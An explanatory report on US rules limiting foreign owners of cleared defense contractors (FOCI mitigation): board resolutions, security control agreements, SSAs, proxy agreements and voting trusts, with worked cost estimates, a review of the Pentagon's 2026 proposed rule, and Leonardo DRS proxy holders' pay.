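# What foreign ownership mitigation costs cleared defense contractors, and what it would cost AI developers

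## How the United States limits foreign owners of companies with classified contracts

Foreign investors may own American companies that do classified work for the US government, and some own such companies outright. The owner must not gain access to classified information or use its position to disrupt the work. The government calls a foreign interest's power over a US company foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when that power could compromise classified information or contracts. To hold classified contracts, a company under FOCI must normally adopt a mitigation instrument, which is a resolution or agreement that limits what the owner can do. These instruments range from the lightest, a formal statement by the company's board, to the heaviest, under which the owner transfers title to its shares to American trustees.

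Under these arrangements, the company may have to pay directors it would not otherwise have appointed, hire compliance staff and run its own networks. The owner may also lose its say in a business it paid for. The cost depends first on which instrument the government requires, and that depends largely on the foreign owner's shares and board seats.

The main rules are in section 117.11 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for contractors that handle classified information. The eCFR is the government's continuously updated online edition of the code. A companion directive, eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, covers the same subject for government agencies. Most companies deal only with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon body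 that clears companies and approves and supervises their FOCI arrangements. Civilian departments such as Justice and State have signed agreements to use its services, so, according to the law firm memo White & Case's *FOCI Update*, DCSA manages the vast majority of the government's FOCI matters.

### The facility clearance

A facility clearance is the government's determination that a company may have access to classified information. Despite the name, it is mostly a judgment about the company. The government decides separately whether the company may store classified material on its premises.

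Larkmoor Systems, an invented company, writes sonar software in Virginia. It cannot apply for a clearance itself. Under the rules in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for a contract or bid that requires access. If the Navy sponsors Larkmoor for a contract classified Secret, the company must show that it exists under US law, operates in the United States and has a record of honest dealing. It also needs three cleared officials: a senior manager with ultimate authority over the site, a facility security officer who runs the security program, and an official in charge of detecting insider threats.

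Every cleared company carries these burdens, whoever owns it. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, the agency's public guide, confirms that a foreign-owned company must meet all the requirements that apply to any other cleared firm, in addition to the mitigation requirements. The security officer's basic salary is therefore not a cost of foreign ownership, though extra hours spent monitoring the foreign owner may be.

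DCSA can also invalidate or revoke a company's clearance. If the clearance is invalidated, the company may not bid on or receive new classified contracts, and may continue existing ones only if the contracting agency agrees. If it is revoked, the company must return or dispose of all the classified material it holds. A company that depends on defense work therefore has to weigh the cost of mitigation against the loss of that work.

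### When foreign ownership becomes FOCI

Under the eCFR manual, a US company is under foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. The power can be indirect, and it counts even if it has never been used. A "foreign interest" can be a government, a company organized abroad, or any person who is neither a citizen nor a national of the United States.

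The section sets no minimum shareholding. Officials weigh several factors together, including any record of espionage against US targets, past unauthorized technology transfers, the sensitivity of the information, the size of the foreign stake at each level up to the ultimate parent, and any ownership by a foreign government. Two investors with identical stakes can therefore get quite different terms.

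DCSA learns about these matters through Standard Form 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests, which a company completes when it seeks a clearance and again when the facts change significantly. *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the form's contents. The company must report whether any foreign person owns, directly or indirectly, 5% or more of its shares, voting interests or capital commitments, tracing ownership up through parent companies and investment funds to the funds' limited partners. It must also report its directors' and executives' nationality and foreign ties, its foreign revenue, and its debts and contracts with foreign parties. DCSA often asks for supporting documents too, including the capitalization table, shareholder agreements and any side letters that give an investor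 special rights.

The government revised the form in May 2025. According to the law firm notice *Wiley Updates DCSA and FOCI Handbook for 2025*, the new version asks for more about ownership structures, debts and foreign research ties, and lowers the threshold for reporting foreign revenue to 15%. At a March 2026 meeting between officials and contractors, industry member Jane Dinkel argued that Question 11, which covers agreements with foreign persons, is so broad that answering it takes months of internal coordination over irrelevant commercial arrangements (Information Security Oversight Office, *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Dinkel also wanted more than the current 30 days to report significant changes. This is the industry's own account, and it doesn't include a dollar figure.

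When a company answers "yes" on the form, DCSA decides whether the company is under FOCI, how serious the risk is, and what would reduce it to an acceptable level. According to a DCSA fact sheet (2024), counterintelligence analysts' threat analysis informs the mitigation strategy and, in some cases, the denial or revocation of a clearance.

A company can be under FOCI without having foreign shareholders, for example because it owes money to a foreign bank or earns much of its revenue from one foreign customer. In these cases, officials can ask it to change the loan, find other customers, or separate the classified business from the rest. The five instruments below deal with ownership.

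A company under FOCI that is seeking its first clearance gets no access to classified information until mitigation is in place. A company that already has a clearance may keep it while negotiating mitigation in good faith, provided there is no sign that classified information is at risk. A cleared company must notify DCSA when it starts negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer and include a mitigation plan with the notice. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments across the economy, may examine the same deal in parallel on its own timetable.

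### The five instruments, from lightest to heaviest

Suppose now that Brattvik, an equally invented industrial group from Norway, buys into Larkmoor in three steps.

At first Brattvik buys 10% of the voting shares and has no right to a board seat. A board resolution may be enough. Larkmoor's board identifies Brattvik, states the type and number of its shares, acknowledges the company's security obligations, and certifies that Brattvik does not need classified information and will not get it. The board must renew the certification every year. The eCFR directive adds a promise to keep the shareholder and its representatives out of positions from which they could influence classified work. Brattvik goes on voting its own 10%, nobody new joins the board, and section 117.11 attaches no limit to the company's classified access. DCSA also uses a "special" board resolution, which Kitzman (2023),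 in *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update*, reserves for minority holdings where the risk comes from operational ties and influence. (Matthew Kitzman headed the DCSA division that vets companies.)

Brattvik then raises its stake to 30% and gains the right to appoint a director. Larkmoor now needs the next instrument, a security control agreement, which applies when Americans still control the company but the foreign shareholder has a claim to representation on the board. Brattvik keeps its votes and gets its board seat, but Larkmoor must appoint at least one outside director. This director must be a US citizen who lives in the country, holds a security clearance, has no prior ties to Larkmoor or Brattvik, and is approved by DCSA. Larkmoor's access to classified information remains unrestricted.

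The mitigation DCSA requires depends less on the size of a foreign stake than on the power it gives the investor. DCSA illustrates the board resolution with a British national holding 10% and the security control agreement with a Danish corporation holding 25%, but in both examples the agency looks at whether the stake carries a board appointment. A company would need a security control agreement if a 10% investor negotiated a board seat. It would need stricter measures if a 30% investor effectively controlled it, for example because the other shareholders were small and scattered.

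Finally Brattvik buys the whole company. It now has effective control, and three instruments are possible.

Under a special security agreement (SSA), Brattvik still exercises its rights as an owner, including voting, and its representatives sit on the board with a direct voice in the business. The approved outside directors must outnumber them. DCSA's standard layout has three outside directors, one or two cleared officers of the company, and one or two "inside directors" who represent the owner and hold no clearance. Brattvik, which owns every share, therefore fills at most two of the five to seven seats. The SSA also brings the first real limit on classified access, which applies to especially sensitive categories called proscribed information.

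A proxy agreement removes Brattvik from the boardroom. Three cleared US citizens, the proxy holders, vote its shares and sit on the board, and only they may elect the other directors. They must be as free of earlier ties as outside directors are. Brattvik keeps the legal title and the profits. It also keeps a right of approval over a few decisions that could destroy or dispose of its property:

- a sale of the company's assets or a substantial part of them
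- pledges and mortgages on its stock
- mergers and reorganizations
- dissolution
- a bankruptcy filing

The proxy holders decide everything else completely independently of the owner, although the two sides may consult where the law and the agreement allow. Larkmoor must also be organized and financed so that it could survive as a business without Brattvik. In return, Larkmoor's access to classified information has no FOCI limits.

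DCSA describes the voting trust as substantially the same as the proxy agreement. The difference is that Brattvik would transfer legal title as well as its votes to the trustees. Since the trust gives the company no greater access than a proxy agreement does, an owner gets no obvious benefit under these rules from giving up title too.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who votes the foreign shares | Who sits on the board | Classified access |
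|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Minority stake, no right to a board seat (Brattvik at 10%) | The owner | No change | No FOCI limit |
| Security control agreement | Minority stake with a right to a board seat, US control (Brattvik at 30%) | The owner | Owner's representative and at least one outside director | No FOCI limit |
| Special security agreement | Foreign ownership or control (Brattvik at 100%) | The owner | Owner's representatives, outnumbered by outside directors, plus cleared officers | Proscribed information may need a special determination |
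| Proxy agreement | Same as the SSA | Proxy holders | Three proxy holders and directors they elect, none representing the owner | No FOCI limit |
| Voting trust | Same as the SSA | Trustees, who also hold title | Three trustees and directors they elect, none representing the owner | No FOCI limit |

Unlike a board resolution, each of the four agreements requires a government security committee, which is a permanent board committee that oversees classified and export-controlled matters, and a technology control plan, which sets out how the company will keep foreign staff and visitors away from protected technology. DCSA can also require plans for networks, shared services and office locations, and it does not treat the mitigation as final until it has approved every plan it requires. The committee then meets DCSA at least once a year and files an annual compliance report. SSAs, proxy agreements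 and voting trusts expire after five years, so the company must expect to negotiate again.

In practice, DCSA treats the templates as starting points. The law firm Holland & Knight (2022) reported that DCSA was moving away from "cookie-cutter" structures and adding provisions to suit each company's circumstances. Two companies with the same instrument may therefore have different costs.

### Choosing between an SSA and a proxy agreement

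For a wholly owned company, the choice depends on how much the owner values having a say in the company and how much the company needs proscribed information. The eCFR manual lists five kinds: Top Secret information; communications security material, such as the secrets behind government encryption; Restricted Data, which concerns nuclear weapons and nuclear material; information in special access programs, which have tighter controls than the ordinary classification levels; and sensitive compartmented information, which derives from intelligence sources and methods.

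*FOCI* (Koleff, 2025), a briefing by the security director of a company that operates under a proxy agreement, gives the rule of thumb that Secret work requires an SSA and Top Secret work requires a proxy agreement. The rule is a sound first guess, but it has two exceptions. Some Restricted Data is marked only Secret but is still proscribed. And a company under an SSA can work with proscribed information if the government makes a national interest determination, a finding that such access is consistent with US national security interests.

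Suppose Larkmoor has an SSA and the Navy wants it to use intelligence reports in its sonar work. The Navy must justify the need, and the Defense Department then makes the determination. Because the reports are sensitive compartmented information, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must also concur. The Energy Department must concur for Restricted Data, and the National Security Agency for communications security information. If the responsible agency refuses, Larkmoor gets no access to that category, and the Defense Department must consider whether the company needs a different mitigation instrument.

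The eCFR directive gives the concurring agency 30 days to answer, but an agency that asks for more information within that time then has to provide only a progress update every 30 days until it decides. After a favorable answer, Larkmoor would not need a new concurrence to renew its contract or its SSA, or to take new task orders, as long as the terms and the category of information stayed the same. The determination would not let Brattvik see any of that information. A Department of the Air Force handbook states that such a determination does not authorize disclosure to a foreign government, company or citizen.

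Owners from four allied countries can avoid the procedure. Section 842 of Public Law 115-232 removed the requirement for certain companies in the "national technology and industrial base", which title 10 of the US Code defines as covering the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Congress added New Zealand in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. The operating manual's list of countries still omits it, but the manual uses the title 10 definition to describe the companies concerned. The exemption covers a US subsidiary under an SSA only if its ultimate parent and every intermediate parent are in countries that belong to the base. If Brattvik were British, Larkmoor could keep Brattvik's directors and still handle Top Secret information without a determination. Larkmoor would lose the exemption if there were a Dutch holding company between the two.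 Brattvik does not qualify because it is a Norwegian group, and Norway belongs to NATO but not to the base.

This is the current law, although some official guidance is out of date. DCSA's guide still cites a paragraph of an older manual and describes the contracting agency as completing the determination. The rule that created section 117.11, published in the Federal Register (2020), gave that decision to the security agency in charge, which is the Defense Department for military contracts. The same wording was in force on July 17, 2026. Officials' internal procedures may soon change, however. They come from a separate manual, the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), which the Pentagon last amended in December 2021. According to the Information Security Oversight Office minutes, a Pentagon representative told the advisory committee in March 2026 that a new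 version would go out for a month of review.

A large foreign owner can use different instruments for different parts of its US business. Koleff describes a structure in which a foreign parent owns a US parent company under an SSA, and the US parent owns two subsidiaries under proxy agreements. The foreign owner keeps a say in the US parent, and the subsidiaries do the most sensitive work. Because the US parent is itself under mitigation, it can act as a buffer and supply its subsidiaries with services such as finance and human resources under an approved agreement. This limits how much of the group operates without the owner's involvement, but the group must run two kinds of mitigation at once.

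A company that cannot or will not accept a mitigation instrument can avoid mitigation only through a limited eligibility, which the government can grant for a single contract in exceptional circumstances. The contracting agency must declare the company's access essential, and the owner's country must normally have an industrial security agreement with the United States. A company that a foreign government owns or controls cannot use this route for proscribed information.

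### How many companies operate under mitigation

In the latest available total, a DCSA figure that Holland & Knight reported in September 2022, more than 600 facilities were under some form of FOCI mitigation. There appears to be no public count by instrument, so we don't know how many of these facilities have a simple board resolution and how many have proxy holders. Without that breakdown, we can't calculate the total cost by multiplying the typical cost of each instrument by the number of companies that bear it. The number of companies may also be below 600, since one company can have several cleared facilities.

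DCSA handles roughly 2,000 FOCI reviews a year of companies doing classified work, according to DLA Piper. This is consistent with the smaller number of mitigation agreements, since a review is not the same as an agreement.

On May 7, 2026, the Defense Department proposed to extend disclosure and mitigation of foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) to unclassified contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million (Federal Register, 2026). The rule would implement a law Congress passed for fiscal year 2020 that requires contractors to disclose their beneficial owners to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). According to DLA Piper, the agency is preparing for more than 40,000 assessments a year. Companies would have three business days to report a change that might put them under FOCI, and 90 calendar days to carry out any mitigation after an award or the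 discovery of a risk. Contracts for commercial products and services would be exempt unless a designated senior official found a national security risk in a particular contract.

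## What counts as a direct cost, and what official estimates leave out

A direct cost of mitigation is money spent to set up or run the arrangement that limits the foreign owner. Larkmoor, the invented sonar company, has direct costs when it pays its outside directors, hires a compliance officer or buys an email system separate from Brattvik's. Each of these payments leaves an invoice or payroll record, so an accountant could add them up.

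Mitigation can also cause indirect losses. Larkmoor may lose business because a Navy office prefers a bidder without a foreign owner. Brattvik may lose the benefit of combining its engineering team with Larkmoor's. Both may lose time waiting for government approvals. These losses could easily exceed the direct cost, but they are very hard to measure because nobody knows which contracts Larkmoor would have won or how well the combined team would have worked. The direct cost is therefore a minimum estimate of the total cost to a company and its owner.

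Some items are hard to classify. Suppose Brattvik runs the payroll for all its other subsidiaries, but DCSA will not let it do so for Larkmoor. Larkmoor's bill for its own payroll service is a direct cost. If we also added the saving Brattvik had hoped to make by sharing the service, we would count the same loss twice. During a delay, lawyers' fees are a direct cost, but the revenue Larkmoor fails to earn is not.

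### Gross cost, incremental cost and a formula

The gross cost is everything the company spends on the people and systems that the arrangement uses. The incremental cost is the gross cost minus what the same company would have spent on them if it did the same classified work under an American owner. It would still have employed a facility security officer and protected its networks, so only the extra hours and equipment count toward the incremental cost.

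The incremental cost of an outside director can be much less than the director's fee. A company listed on a stock exchange has to pay independent directors anyway, so if an outside director takes a seat that another independent director would have filled, the incremental cost is only the difference in pay. A wholly owned subsidiary might otherwise have a board of its own managers, who get nothing extra for attending, so the outside director's whole fee is incremental.

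Timing matters too. Larkmoor pays lawyers to negotiate the agreement once, but it pays its directors every year. To compare the two, we can spread the one-off spending over the life of the agreement, which is five years for a special security agreement (SSA), a proxy agreement or a voting trust. The cost for one year is then:

*yearly cost = directors' pay and expenses + added staff + separation measures + outside audits + set-up cost spread over the agreement's life − what the company would spend anyway*

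Directors here include proxy holders and trustees. Separation measures are the networks, offices and services that the company must run apart from its owner. Set-up cost includes legal fees, finding directors and installing new systems. The last term subtracts only spending already counted in the sum. If Larkmoor lists only newly created jobs under "added staff", it subtracts nothing for them.

This example uses made-up amounts to show the arithmetic. Larkmoor spends $500,000 setting up its SSA.

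| Item | Gross cost per year | Would spend anyway | Incremental cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' pay and expenses | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Added staff | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Separation measures | $250,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Outside audits | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Set-up cost, spread over five years | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total | $900,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |

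Larkmoor could truthfully report that mitigation costs it $900,000 a year, $700,000 a year, or $1.1 million. The last figure is the extra cash it spends in the first year, when it pays the whole set-up bill. In each of the next four years, it spends an extra $600,000. A published figure is hard to use unless the company also discloses how it calculated the figure.

The formula gives the company's cost, but the owner and the government also pay. Brattvik needs its own lawyers for the negotiation, and its staff spend time following the rules on contact with Larkmoor. As the sole shareholder, Brattvik also bears Larkmoor's costs through lower profits. The government pays for DCSA's supervision, and Larkmoor may recover part of its security spending through the overhead it charges on government contracts. Adding the three parties' costs without removing these transfers would count some dollars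 twice.

### The 2011 bill for investigating directors

The Pentagon has published one cost figure specifically about mitigation agreements. In an interim rule of April 9, 2014, on how government offices should handle FOCI cases, it put the 2011 cost of background investigations for outside directors, proxy holders and trustees at $181,791. The government investigates them because they must be eligible for access at the level of the company's clearance.

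It reached that figure by multiplying the number of companies by the average number of directors or proxy holders, and then by the price of an investigation. The price was $228 for a Secret clearance and $4,005 for Top Secret. With two misprints corrected, the calculation is:

| Agreement and clearance level | Companies | People per company | Price per investigation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
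| Security control agreement, Secret | 3 | 2 | $228 | $1,368 |
| SSA, Secret | 12 | 3 | $228 | $8,208 |
| Security control agreement, Top Secret | 2 | 2 | $4,005 | $16,020 |
| SSA, Top Secret | 4 | 3 | $4,005 | $48,060 |
| Proxy agreement, Top Secret | 9 | 3 | $4,005 | $108,135 |
| All | 30 | 85 people in total | | $181,791 |

The misprints are in the inputs. The line for SSAs at the Secret level uses the Top Secret price of $4,005, which would give $144,180 instead of the printed $8,208. The line for security control agreements at the Top Secret level lists three directors per company, although the text above it gives an average of two. With the inputs as printed, the total would be $325,773. But the printed results match the correct inputs and add up to $181,791, so the misprints don't affect the total.

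That total comes to about $2,139 per person, or $6,060 per company. But the Pentagon described the investigations as government costs "not levied on contractors", so none of the money belongs in Larkmoor's formula. The total covers only the cost of checking that the 85 people were fit to serve, not their pay.

The rule's head counts are still useful. The average security control agreement had two outside directors, although the regulations require only one, and the average SSA or proxy agreement had three outside directors or proxy holders. The rule also gives a rare official breakdown by instrument, with five security control agreements, 16 SSAs, nine proxy agreements and no voting trusts. The wording is ambiguous, but these are probably the companies that the Pentagon cleared during 2011, not all those then under mitigation, because 30 companies would be a very small total compared with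 the more than 600 facilities that DCSA counted in 2022.

In the same document, the Pentagon mentioned much larger sums without calculating them. It wrote that FOCI measures save "billions of dollars" by keeping classified information from foreign interests, and that mitigation lets foreign-owned companies win billions of dollars in classified contracts. It also acknowledged that slow national interest determinations raise the government's costs by delaying contracts. None of these claims is an estimate of what a company pays to comply.

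### What the Pentagon priced in 2026

More recent cost estimates accompany the May 2026 proposal to extend FOCI rules to unclassified work. Under the text in the Federal Register, a contracting officer could not award or modify a contract worth more than $5 million, or exercise an option to extend it, unless the company had an "eligible" status in the National Industrial Security System (NISS), DCSA's online system for cleared contractors. Prime contractors would have to ensure that their subcontractors above the threshold had the same status. A company without a clearance would count as under FOCI if a foreign interest could influence it in a way that might compromise sensitive data, threaten national security or harm its work on the contract.

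The Pentagon estimated that the rule could affect 37,740 firms. It started with an average of 3,774 companies a year that won awards above $5 million in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, excluding purely commercial awards. It multiplied that number by two, assuming two bidders for each award, and then by five, assuming five subcontractors for each winning company. The estimate therefore includes five subcontractors for each losing bidder but omits the 7,548 bidders themselves. It also treats every subcontractor as a different firm. The Pentagon classed 21,511 of the 37,740 firms, or 57%, as small businesses. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described the change as a nearly 20-fold expansion.

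The estimates are also uncertain because of how they treat commercial contracts, which are exempt unless a designated senior official overrides the exemption. The Pentagon wrote that it could not know how often this would happen, so it assumed that there would be no overrides. The title "designated senior official" was a placeholder for an official who did not yet exist.

The rule contains three cost figures. Two come from estimates the Pentagon had already prepared under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to estimate how long people will spend on federal forms.

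| Task | Pentagon's total | Number of companies behind the total | Cost per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing Standard Form 328, the disclosure of foreign interests | $7,352,560 | 62,950 | $117 |
| Entering and updating records in NISS | $712,281 | 11,671 | $61 |
| Checking before each bid that the information is current | $168,534 | 7,548 | $22 |

A company that files one form, uses NISS for a year and makes two bids would spend about $200, the sum of the last column. Dividing the sum of the three totals, $8,233,375, by 37,740 firms gives $218 per firm, but this average is misleading because each total covers a different group of companies. The 62,950 filers in the Department of Defense's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2024) include applicants for facility clearances, small businesses seeking research awards and firms that assess contractors' cybersecurity. The 11,671 companies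 in the Department of Defense's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2025) use the existing system for cleared contractors, and the new rule could more than triple their number.

Even that figure depends on odd assumptions about wages. The Pentagon allowed 100 minutes for the form at an implied labor cost of about $70 an hour, but three hours a year for NISS at an implied cost of only about $20 an hour. At $70 an hour, the NISS work would cost $210, and the company's total would rise to roughly $350. For checks before each bid, the Pentagon assumed that 7,548 companies would each make two bids a year and spend ten minutes per bid, at $66.23 an hour. Those inputs give about $166,635, roughly 1% less than the published amount.

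The $200 is all for disclosure. Companies would file the form whether or not they had a foreign owner, so most of that amount would not count as an incremental cost of mitigation. Only the extra time that a company with foreign investors spends tracing them and collecting documents would count.

The Pentagon left mitigation out of its estimate, stating that the costs of the "technical requirements related to the FOCI risk mitigation" were outside the rule's scope. It referred readers to a later section for an explanation, but that section covers only paperwork approvals. Yet the rule would require a company to agree to whatever mitigation measures the government identified and carry them out within 90 days. The Pentagon did not estimate how many of the 37,740 firms would have to do so, or which measures they would need.

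The omitted mitigation costs could be much larger than all the costs the Pentagon estimated. If only 1% of the firms, about 377, needed mitigation and each spent $100,000 a year on it, the total would be nearly $38 million a year, more than four times the three paperwork totals combined. Both assumptions are arbitrary, but low.

A separate form for prospective directors has the same limitation. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes regulations, reports in *DoD Updates Form to Keep Secrets Safe from Foreign Snoops* (2026) that the Pentagon expects about 256 people to complete its questionnaires for outside directors and proxy holders, at 45 minutes each, for a total of 192 hours a year. The 256 include both the candidates and the officials who nominate them, and the hours don't include the directors' work on the board.

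### What industry disputes

By mid-July 2026 the docket for the Department of Defense's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026) held 37 public comments. The fullest published response on cost comes from the Council of Defense and Space Industry Associations, an alliance of eight trade groups. CODSIA (2026) rejected the Pentagon's view that the rule "simply" requires disclosure and, where necessary, mitigation. Its list of missing costs includes:

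- legal review and the tracing of owners through parent companies and investors
- joining NISS and updating the information there
- managing subcontractors
- negotiating and carrying out mitigation
- delays to bids, options and contract changes, and business lost as a result

Only some of these are direct costs of mitigation. Ownership tracing is mostly a cost of disclosure, and the last item is delay and lost business. The cost of negotiating and carrying out mitigation fits the formula exactly, but the Pentagon had expressly excluded it. CODSIA asked the Pentagon to recalculate its estimates to cover "the full cost of compliance", including mitigation and supply chain administration, but did not offer its own estimate. CODSIA's members would have to pay these costs, so they have an interest in emphasizing them, but the gap they identified is plain from the rule itself.

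CODSIA also objected to the deadline, which would give a company ten business days after a notice from DCSA to start a plan and confirm that it would comply with the agency's recommendations. CODSIA argued that a company cannot responsibly design changes to investors' rights or governance documents in that time, since parent companies, lenders and outside lawyers may all have to take part. It singled out small businesses and companies new to the FOCI process. They would have to hire advisers for work that an established defense contractor might give to its existing security staff, so the same measures could cost them more to set up.

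The 100-minute estimate for Standard Form 328 is also disputed. In *Responses to FRN Comments*, DCSA's replies to public comments on the revised form, a security officer with 30 years' experience warned of "a substantial increase in reporting requirements for almost every company". The officer feared that a firm supporting the US government abroad might have to identify every local supplier, from lodging to water. DCSA replied that companies need only make reasonable good-faith efforts, and that the question covers foreign products and services used in government work. Jane Dinkel, the industry representative who spoke to officials in March 2026, estimated that a single question would take months to answer.

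Both sides could be right. The 100 minutes is an average over nearly 63,000 filers, many of which probably have no foreign investors and little to report. A company with several foreign funds among its shareholders could need weeks without moving the average much, so the average is a poor guide to how long filing takes the companies most likely to need mitigation.

Other commenters focused on delay. The Professional Services Council (PSC), also a member of CODSIA, warned of slower acquisitions and barriers for subcontractors, but its published summary contains no cost figure. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reported similar worries among procurement lawyers, and complaints that the commercial exemption is unclear. CODSIA cited findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that NISS is slow, often out of service and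 dependent on manual data entry. If so, the Pentagon's estimate of three hours a year for using the system may be too low even for companies with simple ownership.

The rule does not appear to be final. In May 2026, the law firm Covington expected a final version later that year (*Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements*, 2026), but in November, PolicyRisk's *DOD demands contractors spill on foreign ownership to protect secrets* (2026) still listed it as a proposal. The Pentagon could add an estimate of mitigation costs when it responds to the comments.

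### Attempts to measure what companies spend

The government has tried to measure contractors' security spending, but not the part caused by foreign ownership. Executive Order 12829 requires the Department of Defense to report the costs of the industrial security program each year to the Information Security Oversight Office, so the department surveyed contractors. Its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2017) put the number of respondents at 1,014 and the time for each response at 30 minutes.

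Even if the survey separated companies under mitigation from the rest, its public results would not show it. In a 2009 statement about the same survey, the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, said it combined the answers into one estimate of the cost of classification-related activities. It reported only that estimate and kept individual companies' data in its own records. The estimate mixes the ordinary costs of holding a clearance with any costs of mitigation, so it gives neither the gross nor the incremental cost of a FOCI agreement.

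More recently, GAO reported in *Industrial Security* (2026) that DCSA spent more than $160 million on its industrial security mission in fiscal year 2025 and relied on over 470 staff. That money paid for supervising all cleared contractors, including those with no foreign owner. Neither GAO nor the Pentagon appears to have published an estimate of what mitigation costs the companies.

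## What proxy holders, trustees and outside directors are paid

Directors' pay is the first item in the cost formula and the easiest to document, because a company listed on an American stock exchange must publish what it pays each director. The best example is Leonardo DRS, a defense electronics company in Arlington, Virginia. Its shares trade on Nasdaq, but the Italian defense group Leonardo owns 71.3% of them, and the Italian state owns about 30% of Leonardo. DRS therefore operates under a proxy agreement. In 2025 it paid its five proxy holders $1,449,920 in cash and stock, or about $290,000 each.

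An unlisted company like Larkmoor would probably pay far less. The only published figures for a wider group of foreign-owned contractors date from the 1990s and range from $1,500 to $75,000 a year. The DRS total is also not entirely a cost of foreign ownership, since DRS would have needed a board anyway.

### Who can serve, and how many a company needs

The Defense Security Service's *Qualifications for Outside Directors/Proxy Holders/Trustees* sets the same citizenship, residence, clearance and independence requirements for trustees as for outside directors and proxy holders. The agency can make exceptions to the rule on nominees' earlier ties to the company, for example when those ties are old or slight.

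The agency also judges whether a nominee would do the job well. In the Defense Security Service's *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018), officials worried that a board of only security experts might let the business fail while following the mitigation agreement to the letter, and that executives alone might make money but lose secrets. They therefore planned to consider the mix of skills across the whole board. They also expected to reject anyone who already sat on more than three other boards, and to withdraw approval from anyone who did not finish basic training within 45 days.

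Companies choose from a small group. In Holland & Knight's podcast *FOCI Mitigation* (2024), the lawyer Antonia Tzinova described typical candidates as former senior officials and retired officers, some of them generals, who also have management experience. Tzinova put the number of companies under "such a form of mitigation" at about 170 to 176. If that means companies with outside directors or proxy holders, and each has three, there are a little over 500 of these seats.

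A company usually has three outside directors under an SSA or three proxy holders under a proxy agreement, but DRS must have at least five proxy holders. The other four seats on its nine-seat board go to the chief executive and to three people whom the proxy holders choose from candidates proposed by Leonardo's US holding company. DRS and the holding company can agree to enlarge the board, but there must always be at least as many proxy holders as other directors. Adding another director can therefore mean paying for another proxy holder as well.

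### Who sets the pay and who bears it

The foreign parent negotiates pay with each candidate before the appointment, so that it cannot later use money to influence the director. Tzinova said the two sides usually sign an agreement covering the starting pay and the conditions for any increase, which may include business targets.

Under Leonardo DRS's current proxy agreement, attached to its *Form 8-K* (2025), the shareholder approves the proxy holders' pay, DRS pays it, and DCSA receives a copy of the terms. DRS may raise a proxy holder's pay in line with normal practice at US public companies, but nobody may cut it during that person's tenure. Under an earlier version, Leonardo DRS's *Amended and Restated Proxy Agreement*, the proxy holders negotiated their pay with the shareholder, and the terms could not be changed afterward. Neither version gives DCSA an explicit right to reject the amount.

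DRS also pays the proxy holders' travel and other reasonable expenses. Leonardo DRS's *Proxy Statement* (2025) reports that these ranged from $0 to $19,128 per director in 2024. The five people who served as proxy holders in 2025 received a total of $37,685 for expenses in 2024, less than 3% of their total compensation that year.

These payments reduce DRS's profits, so its shareholders bear the cost in proportion to their stakes. Leonardo's share of the proxy holders' 2025 pay is about $1.03 million and the other investors' share is about $416,000, before tax and before anything DRS recovers through its government contracts. Brattvik, as Larkmoor's only shareholder, would bear all of Larkmoor's cost.

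### What Leonardo DRS paid in 2025

Leonardo DRS paid each director who was not an employee $110,000 in cash and about $160,000 in stock, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026). The chair of each board committee received another $20,000, and the lead director another $40,000. DRS pays no fees for attending meetings.

| Director in 2025 | Proxy holder? | Cash | Stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
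| Frances Townsend (lead director and committee chair) | Yes | $170,000 | $159,984 | $329,984 |
| David Carey (committee chair) | Yes | $130,000 | $159,984 | $289,984 |
| Kenneth Krieg (committee chair) | Yes | $130,000 | $159,984 | $289,984 |
| Louis Brothers | Yes | $110,000 | $159,984 | $269,984 |
| George Casey | Yes | $110,000 | $159,984 | $269,984 |
| *Five proxy holders* | | *$650,000* | *$799,920* | *$1,449,920* |
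| Mary Gallagher (committee chair) | No | $130,000 | $159,984 | $289,984 |
| Gail Baker | No | $110,000 | $159,984 | $269,984 |
| Eric Salzman | No | $110,000 | $159,984 | $269,984 |
| *Three other directors* | | *$350,000* | *$479,952* | *$829,952* |

DRS reported $4.2 billion of new orders in 2025, 1.2 times its revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $3.5 billion. The proxy holders' pay was about 0.04% of that. A company with sales of $20 million would have to spend more than 7% of its revenue to pay five people the same amounts.

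The total had risen by about 4% since 2024, when the same five people received $1,400,050 before expenses. DRS had raised the basic cash and stock payments but cut the payment for chairing a committee from $40,000 to $20,000. The three committee chairs among the proxy holders therefore received $10,000 less in cash, although larger stock awards left their totals slightly higher. DRS made these changes in January 2025, two months before the current agreement took effect. A similar cut today might breach the ban on reducing a proxy holder's terms, so DRS has to be more careful about granting increases.

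DRS will probably pay its proxy holders more again in 2026. Townsend became chair in January, and DRS replaced the lead director's $40,000 with a $140,000 stock award for the chair. On those terms, five proxy holders would cost about $1.55 million in a full year. Most of the increase has little to do with mitigation, because the previous chair was also the chief executive and received no separate pay for board service, and any company that gave the job to someone outside management would expect to pay for it.

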